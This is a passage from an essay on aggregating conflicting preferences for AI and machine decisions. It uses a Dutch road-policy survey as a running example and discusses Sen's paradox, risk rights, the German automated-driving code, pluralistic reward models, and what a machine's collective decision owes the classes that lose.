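A right can give one person the final say on something. In 1970 Sen proved that even a minimal set of such rights can conflict with the Pareto condition. His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned in Britain as obscene. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

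| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book himself. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so to respect his right, society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so society must also rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so under the Pareto condition society must rank "Prude" above "Lewd". The three rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome society chooses, another ranks higher.

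One response is to ignore preferences about other people's private affairs, as some of the filters discussed earlier would. Without Lewd's wish to improve Prude, there is no unanimous preference to respect, and Lewd reads the book. Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could instead waive their rights. If Prude insists on his right not to read, Lewd will read the book, which is Prude's worst outcome. Prude therefore has a reason to agree to read it himself, which both men prefer. Sen objected that enforcing such an agreement would be intrusive, since someone would have to check that Prude was really reading.

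Robert Nozick argued that rights remove some choices from society rather than rank outcomes. Society may then choose only among the outcomes that remain. Prude chooses not to read the book, Lewd chooses to read it, and society has nothing left to decide. This removes the contradiction, although both men would still have preferred a different outcome.

Nozick's account fits road policy best, because laws usually limit what a government may choose rather than add a term to its calculations. But Sen's rights cover private matters, and each of the 16 Dutch policies changes taxes, journeys and danger for many people. A right that limits road policy therefore has to protect people from the choices of others.

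### Is there a right not to be put at risk?

A right never to be put in danger would forbid every road policy, including keeping the present one. In 2017, the year of the survey, 613 people died on Dutch roads, and none of the 16 policies would have prevented more than five deaths a year. Closing the roads would also violate the right, because ambulances could not reach their patients.

A government can instead limit how much risk any one person bears, as Dutch flood law does. Since 2017, the law has aimed to keep the yearly chance of dying in a flood below 1 in 100,000 for everyone who lives behind the dikes. The average chance of dying in traffic that year was about 1 in 28,000, so the road system as a whole would fail the same limit. A higher limit may be reasonable for motorists, who take some of the risk for their own convenience, but it is harder to justify to a child walking to school.

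Even a generous limit could rule out a policy that looks harmless in total. Policy 11 causes 100 more serious injuries a year. If these were spread evenly over 17 million people, each person's risk would rise by 1 in 170,000. If they all fell on 50,000 people who cycle beside faster traffic, each cyclist's risk would rise by 1 in 500. The survey described injuries only as national totals, so its data cannot show whether policy 11 would stay within such a limit.

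The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Motorists endanger one another, but they all gain from being able to drive. A cyclist without a car could object to policy 11 on these grounds if it made her less safe overall, because the tax cut and the faster drive would not benefit her. She could not make the same objection to policy 7. Hansson's test therefore depends on how a policy distributes its benefits as well as its risks.

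### The German ethics code

In 2017, a commission appointed by the German transport ministry issued 20 rules for automated and connected driving. The rules allow for some remaining risk and limit how a car may deal with it. Protecting people takes precedence over other benefits, and the state should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. When an accident is unavoidable, a car must put human life before animals and property. It may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

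The rules also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The commission's reasoning follows German constitutional law. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, because the state would have been using the passengers merely as a means of saving others. Programming a car to brake earlier is different, since it lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will need the protection. The distinction is harder to apply when a car must be programmed to swerve towards one person instead of two.

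Parliament adopted part of the code in 2021, when it allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes. The law requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It does not specify whether a car may consider how many people are in danger. A 2022 EU regulation also bars weighting by personal characteristics, and forbids fully automated vehicles from putting the protection of people inside above that of people outside.

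Such a rule can overturn the result of a survey. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 Dutch university students to choose between possible actions by an automated car, and used their answers to estimate a single set of weights for six features. One feature, "fair innings", was whether the person at risk had already had the chance to live a full life. A car that gave this any weight would treat people differently because of their age, which German law would forbid even if every student wanted it.

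The code is less useful for choosing between road policies. Policy 3 raises injuries and deaths to save money and time, which is hard to reconcile with putting people first. But policy 11 prevents five deaths and causes 100 serious injuries, and a requirement to reduce harm does not specify how many injuries outweigh a death. Human safety also cannot have absolute priority, because cars would then have to move at walking pace. Once the rights have removed the worst options, someone still has to weigh travel time against harm.

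### Separate models for separate people

Sometimes a society can avoid a common decision by letting people choose individually. This is easier with language models than with things people must share, such as roads. Earlier sections described methods that fit one reward model for everyone or one for each group. A developer can also learn how much weight each user puts on traits such as brevity or warmth, so that a user who wants short answers gets them without affecting anyone who prefers detail.

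Personal settings still need limits, because some requests affect other people. A user who likes insults may want the model to insult a colleague. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argued in 2024 for personalisation in tiers, with legal restrictions that apply to everyone, further restrictions chosen by the company, and individual preferences within what remains. This has the same structure as Nozick's account of rights, except that a company sets some of the limits.

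Learning a model for each person takes a lot of data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward models that together reproduce the population's disagreement. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For example, if 65% of people prefer policy 7 to policy 11, 65% of the reward models should score policy 7 higher. Each reward model can be used to train a separate version of the language model with a coherent point of view.

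The method works without data on who gave which answer and without sorting people into groups beforehand. The paper proves that halving the error a developer will tolerate at most roughly doubles the number of models needed. Developers can also leave out extreme viewpoints and keep the set of models nearly calibrated. In the paper's experiments, these sets matched people's split opinions better than the best possible single reward model.

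But models that match every pairwise split may still not match real people. The method uses only pooled comparisons, so it cannot tell apart the two populations in the earlier example, where every vote was a tie. It could produce a reward model that puts the motorway first for a population in which nobody does.

Having several models also leaves open which one to use. Users can pick a version for their own conversations, but a ministry using the models to choose a road policy would still have to choose one, draw lots between them, or combine their scores.

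### Driving styles on a shared road

Some cars already let drivers choose a driving style. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max" to Full Self-Driving, software that drives the car under human supervision. According to the release notes, the profile drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. Reuters reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, had contacted Tesla for more information. The agency said the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

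Making the driver responsible determines who is to blame after a crash, but it gives pedestrians no say in the setting. Regulators sometimes intervene more directly. In 2022, after discussions with the same agency, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable a function that let them roll slowly through stop signs. Germany's 2021 law goes further and requires driverless vehicles to follow the traffic rules on their own, which rules out any setting that lets them speed.

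The Dutch weights show why individual settings can fail even when everyone chooses freely. Suppose a million commuters can switch their cars to a fast setting that saves each 20 minutes per working day. If they all use it, there will be 100 more serious injuries a year. Converting the classes' weights into money gives the following yearly values per person.

| Class | Value of the time saved | Cost of the extra injuries | Net effect if everyone uses the setting |
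|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-focused | €14 | €24 | −€10 |
| Safety-focused | €102 | €596 | −€494 |
| Time-focused | €506 | €219 | +€287 |

A safety-focused commuter gains the full €102 by switching her car to the fast setting, but her car adds only a millionth of the extra injuries. By her own valuation that costs less than a tenth of a cent, so she switches. If everyone reasons this way, the average commuter is about €260 a year worse off, and the safety-focused majority has brought about a result it would vote against. Some in the majority might keep the slow setting on principle, but they would still be exposed to everyone else's fast cars.

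Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made a similar argument in 2017 about how self-driving cars should behave in a crash. If owners could each choose their car's ethics, most might choose to protect themselves, and everyone could end up less safe than under a shared rule. They concluded that a shared ethical setting should be mandatory. Surveys published by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in 2016 support the prediction that owners would protect themselves. Most respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers.

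An individual setting settles a disagreement only if everyone it affects has either chosen it or agreed to bear its effects. A car's seat temperature meets this condition, and the choice between a scenic route and a direct one mostly does. Speed on a public road does not, because a faster car puts pedestrians and other drivers at greater risk. A slower car can also delay the cars behind it, although a delay is usually easier to justify than an injury.

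Gros and colleagues propose a single set of weights, which would avoid the problem because every car would follow it. They suggest updating the weights regularly as society's values change. But their model predicted only 63.8% of the students' choices, and it was not designed to separate random answers from real disagreement. A shared setting also brings back the difficulties of averaging, including the risk that the same minority loses each time.

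A ministry could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum speed for each road and letting passengers choose any reasonable driving style below it. The time-focused class could then take quicker routes, and the safety-focused class could ask for gentler braking. The classes would still disagree about the maximum, so they would need a common rule for setting it.

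## What a machine's collective decision owes each class

Whichever rule sets a speed limit, some road users will travel more slowly than they would like or face more danger than they accept. A losing class might ask only that its votes be counted, or it might also ask for more influence, a reason it can accept, or some redress. Philosophers developed most of these claims for citizens of democracies, and the claims lead to different verdicts on the Dutch contests.

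### An equal vote and nothing more

On the most modest account, people who disagree owe one another an equal say and acceptance of the result. *Democracy and Judicial Review* describes a version in which equal votes give citizens roughly equal political resources, majority rule treats their views impartially, and competition between parties encourages compromise. *When Should the Majority Rule?* adds protection for minority rights but argues for few other limits on majority rule, because the healthiest democracies today empower majorities.

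The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that the losers should comply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, he thinks someone who refuses to pay a tax because she considers it unjust is claiming a greater right than her fellow citizens to decide matters they share. The same would be true of a motorist who reprogrammed her car to ignore a speed limit.

On this account, the two Dutch minorities have no complaint about losing Contest A to a 65% majority. But if a ministry used a weighted sum to choose policy 11 in Contest B, it would wrong the safety-focused majority, however strongly the minorities felt.

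### Influence in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they arguably are in a national election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who are barely affected overrule people who are greatly affected, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider disrespectful.

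Their theorem about weighted votes also allows for priority to the worst off. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that rises more slowly as people become better off. In a vote between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If everyone votes in their own interest, the option with the larger total of f always wins. Suppose f is the square root, and a policy would raise Anna from 1 to 4 and lower Bram from 16 to 9. Bram loses 7 and Anna gains only 3, but each square root changes by 1, so their votes count equally.

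Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend weighted voting against the objection that a government that knew everyone's stakes would not need a vote. They reply that we can know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option she favours. This is a good defence, but it doesn't apply to a machine that uses the Dutch classes, because nobody votes and the estimated weights show both how much a decision matters to each class and which option it favours.

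If we treat the published utilities as stakes, the principle gives policy 7 in Contest A and policy 11 in Contest B, the same results as the weighted sum. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that strong feelings are not enough to show high stakes. Stakes are effects on a person's interests, and measuring them requires a theory of justice. The survey offered every respondent the same changes in tax and travel time, so their stakes were similar on a simple material measure. This favours equal votes and policy 7 in both contests.

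A better measure would account for people's circumstances. A €300 tax matters more to a poor household, and extra injuries matter more to people who cycle beside fast traffic. A designer who wants to defend policy 11 based on stakes needs evidence about these circumstances as well as the choice data.

### Protection from always losing

Christiano thinks that a democracy publicly treats a persistent minority as inferior, even if the minority's members have equal votes, and so loses some of its authority over them. This can happen even when the majority sincerely tries to treat the minority well, because the majority may follow ideas of good treatment that the minority does not share.

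Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, explains that Christiano's remedy is to set a minimum threshold below which no group's interests may fall. Ten criticizes this for bringing outcomes back into a theory that was supposed to rest on fair procedures. If a bad enough outcome can undermine a democracy's authority over a persistent minority, Ten asks why the same isn't true when a legislature treats migrants or prisoners very unjustly. Ten also points out that a persistent minority may exist only because people's interests happen to cluster, without any policy of inequality.

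It is also unclear whether members of a persistent minority lack power. In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (2023), Ingham and Kolodny imagine 2,000,001 white voters who repeatedly outvote 1,000,000 black voters on whether to maintain white supremacy. Arash Abizadeh would say that each white voter has more power because so many others reliably vote the same way. He also argues, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), that majority rule fails to explain the inequality persistent minorities face.

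Ingham and Kolodny disagree, because a single white voter who changed sides would lose. They compare him to a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather. If they are right, the black voters must be objecting to something other than their individual voting power, such as the oppressive policy itself. A designer therefore cannot answer a losing class just by showing that the formula gives each of its members equal weight.

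Majority voting gives the two Dutch minorities their way on most of the survey's pairs of policies, so they would be persistent losers only if the ministry mostly faced choices like Contests A and B. Even then, their claim would be weaker than that of the indigenous peoples whom Christiano considers the clearest cases, because road taxes and journey times affect a much smaller part of life. Their claim would be stronger if the same people also kept losing on housing and wages.

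### A policy justifiable to each person

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling ask not for a share of power but for an AI system's operation to be justified to the people it affects, who may have very different values. In their view, following users' intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless does not provide that justification, so they propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly bases alignment on fair and impartial agreement among people with different values.

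Comparing individual complaints is one way to test whether a policy is justifiable to each person. Ten describes Christiano using such comparisons to defend basic rights, so that many people's small gains cannot together outweigh one person's serious loss. The table applies the idea to the Dutch classes, using the earlier conversion into money.

| | Tax-focused person's loss | Time-focused person's loss | Safety-focused person's loss |
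|---|---|---|---|
| Contest A | €447 if policy 7 wins | €962 if policy 7 wins | €1,263 if policy 3 wins |
| Contest B | €579 if policy 7 wins | €1,174 if policy 7 wins | €388 if policy 11 wins |

If the largest individual complaint decides, policy 7 wins Contest A and policy 11 wins Contest B, whatever the sizes of the classes. The result of Contest A depends on the scale, however, because on the equal-range scale the tax-focused class has the largest complaint and policy 3 wins.

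The result also depends on when we compare the complaints. Before policy 11 takes effect, it adds only a small risk of serious injury for each person, if the risk is spread evenly. A year later, 100 more people have been seriously injured, and any one of them has a much stronger complaint than a commuter who would have lost €1,174. But judging policies by complaints made after the injuries would rule out almost every road, as would a right never to be put at risk, so it seems more reasonable to compare risks beforehand.

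### Equal approval from each side

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes *maximum equal approval* as a standard for chatbot answers on controversial subjects. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on every side. Stray would measure approval by surveying each side.

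Stray rejects the simpler idea that a chatbot should never change anyone's political views. A model trained to have no effect might hide good arguments, or lie, to stop people from changing their minds.

The two parts of the standard can conflict. Suppose one answer is approved by 90% of one side and 80% of the other, while a second is approved by 70% of each. Approval of the second is more equal, but more people on each side approve of the first. Stray also describes the aim as finding the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. That version favours the first answer and is easier to defend.

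Decisions are harder than answers to make acceptable to every side. The table shows the share of each Dutch class that would support each policy over the present situation, according to the logit formula.

| Policy | Tax-focused | Safety-focused | Time-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 3% | 60% |
| 7 | 20% | 63% | 5% |
| 11 | 97% | 32% | 75% |

Policy 11 has the highest minimum, but two-thirds of the largest class would still oppose it. Stray's standard is more useful when the ministry explains its decision. People in the safety-focused class might reject policy 11 but still agree that the ministry described their concerns about injuries fairly.

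### When the majority loses

A government can tell an outvoted minority that more people wanted the other policy. It cannot tell the safety-focused majority this when a weighted sum selects policy 11, so it owes that class a fuller explanation. It would have to show that the minorities had more to lose, and justify comparing losses across classes, which that claim depends on.

If every decision resembled Contest B, the weighted sum would always go against the majority, which is nearly two-thirds of the population. An elected parliament should therefore be able to replace the rule. If parliament saw the results and kept the rule, the majority would at least have had a say in that choice.

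### What changes when a machine applies the rule

Human decisions vary from one official or driver to the next. Suppose the ministry assigned ten decisions like Contest B to ten officials drawn at random from the population, and each followed the preferences of their own class. The minorities would have about a 1% chance of losing all ten. If one machine applied majority rule to all ten, they would lose every one. Inconsistency is unfair in other ways, but it gives minorities some protection that a consistent machine would remove.

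Scale makes this more serious. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, point out that some human drivers already protect themselves at the expense of pedestrians. If self-driving cars did the same, the danger to pedestrians would be built into the transport system instead of depending on which driver they met. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk listed by the AI & Humanity Lab, suggests putting some randomness back into algorithmic decisions so that people's claims count in proportion to their strength.

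People who contribute to a learned model also cannot see what they are deciding. Schuster and Kilov compare two ways of deciding whether a history of substance abuse should affect someone's place on a transplant waiting list. In a referendum, people can debate a stated policy, vote on it and see how the votes produced the result. If a model learns from thousands of judgements about individual patients, nobody knows beforehand what policy it will learn, or afterwards how their answers affected it. Schuster and Kilov conclude that the losers have no good political reason to accept the model's decisions. The 99 Dutch commuters had even less say, because they were answering a study of taboo trade-offs, not choosing how a machine should set policy.

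People who are outvoted on a machine's rule may have no equivalent of the next election, when they could try again to change it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Full-Stack Alignment* that democratic feedback takes years or decades, while technology changes much faster. A pedestrian also can't opt out of other people's cars the way a customer who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another.

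The designer has also chosen the rule, often without authority from the people it governs. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine whether democratic control could prevent such illegitimate coercion. They find serious difficulties and suggest combining public participation with expert judgement and safeguards against any one organisation monopolising AI.

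### Can deliberation narrow the disagreement?

Preference data can show that one group ranks safety above speed and another does the opposite, but not why. Edelman and colleagues argue that this omission makes reasoned disagreements look like differences in taste. Discussion can reveal the reasons and sometimes change people's views.

The best-known attempt to help with this is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the Schulze method to combine the predicted rankings. This voting rule picks the option that beats every other in pairwise votes, if there is one. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

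The studies involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views moved closer together afterward. In the researchers' analysis of the texts, successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The researchers obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

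The process gives a minority influence over the wording, but the Schulze method still lets a cohesive majority decide which statement wins. Agreement on a statement may also hide conflict. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that a language model's single moderate answer can conceal groups with incompatible values. All three Dutch classes might endorse a statement that roads should be safe, fast and affordable, but that statement would not help anyone choose between policies 7 and 11.

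Some people may also stay away from deliberation run by AI. In a later survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to take part in it than in deliberation run by humans. If those who stay away have distinctive views, the process will miss those views.

People could instead discuss the rule before they know how it will affect them. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 2,508 participants, some of whom chose a principle for an AI system without knowing their own position. These participants chose principles that favoured the worst off more often than those who knew their position, and were more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk. The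 Dutch ministry could ask people to choose an aggregation rule before showing them which class it favours.

### How AI developers have used public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. Polis sorted the participants into two groups, which agreed with each other on most statements. The sortition experiment later used this data as a test.

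Anthropic selected statements with a measure called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the rates of agreement in each group. As with the Nash product, a statement scores badly if any group, however small, rejects it. Multiplying the three Dutch classes' rates of support gives 0.24 for policy 11, 0.02 for policy 3 and 0.01 for policy 7.

Statements that divided the groups did not become principles. One was that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Excluding them kept either group from imposing its principles on the other, but left the chatbot without public guidance on the questions where the groups disagreed most.

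In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment project asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. The company compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where they differed, it adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants could influence the document, but OpenAI made the final decisions.

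In early 2026 OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset based on criteria that participants wrote for judging answers. The full version keeps criteria that conflict with one another, while a shorter version keeps only a few compatible ones for each question. The full version is more useful for finding out which views a model has left out.

These projects gave some members of the public a say, but gave people who disagreed with the result no power to overturn it. A public authority that uses a machine to set policy for everyone should do more.

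### Duties to the losing class

The ministry should publish the rule, the weights, the list of options and the changes that would reverse the decision. Each of the accounts above requires this, because if the calculation is secret, people cannot check that their votes counted equally, their stakes were measured or their reasons were considered. Publication also lets readers find mistakes. They can find the misplaced constant in the Dutch figures only because Martinho and colleagues published their tables.

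Publication can help organised groups exaggerate their preferences, so the ministry should announce the rule beforehand but release each group's answers only after the survey closes. If the ministry uses a learned model whose weights nobody can interpret, it should publish both the model's choices and each class's preferences on a standard set of cases.

The machine should also report how often each class prevails and how much each gains or loses, because you can't tell from a single decision whether a class keeps losing. It should count disputed decisions separately, since every class wins the unanimous ones, and it should flag long losing streaks. If a fair lottery gave the time-focused class its 21.5% chance of winning each dispute, that class would lose 20 disputes in a row less than 1% of the time. Such a streak would justify an investigation, though it would not prove that the rule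 was unfair.

People need a way to challenge decisions, and somebody other than the developer should hear the challenge. Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral decision into three stages: evaluating the options on the factors that matter, deciding which options are permissible, and selecting one. A complaint could concern any of these. A cyclist might say that the model leaves out pollution, that a policy is too dangerous to be permissible, or that the ministry should not use a weighted sum to choose. A car cannot wait for an appeal during an emergency, but a successful challenge could change the instructions for every later case.

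The ministry should re-estimate the classes at fixed intervals. Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus in *Who should make the rules that govern AI?* (2023) that developers need to gather people's views repeatedly because they are likely to change. The three-policy Borda count showed that even a small change in the size of a class can matter. Setting the dates in advance would prevent officials from repeating the survey until they liked the answer. Researchers should also check whether AI has influenced the new answers. Stray describes an experiment in which conversations with language models shifted people's voting intentions by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade.

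Finally, the winners should compensate the losers where they can. In Contest B, paying each safety-focused person €388 would cost members of the two minorities an average of €708 each. Policy 11 is worth only €579 to a tax-focused person, so a flat charge would leave tax-focused people worse off. Charging them €400 and time-focused people about €910 would leave both classes better off than under policy 7. But nobody can observe which class a person belongs to, and everyone would have a reason to claim to be safety-focused.

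Compensation in the form of safer roads would avoid this problem. By the safety-focused class's own weights, preventing 65 of the 100 extra injuries under policy 11 would make that policy as good as policy 7, and preventing about 38 would make it as good as the present situation. The ministry could use part of the tax cut to pay for safer junctions, if engineers judged that the money would prevent that many injuries. People who still suffered serious injuries would need separate compensation, because a gain for their class does not make up for their own injuries.
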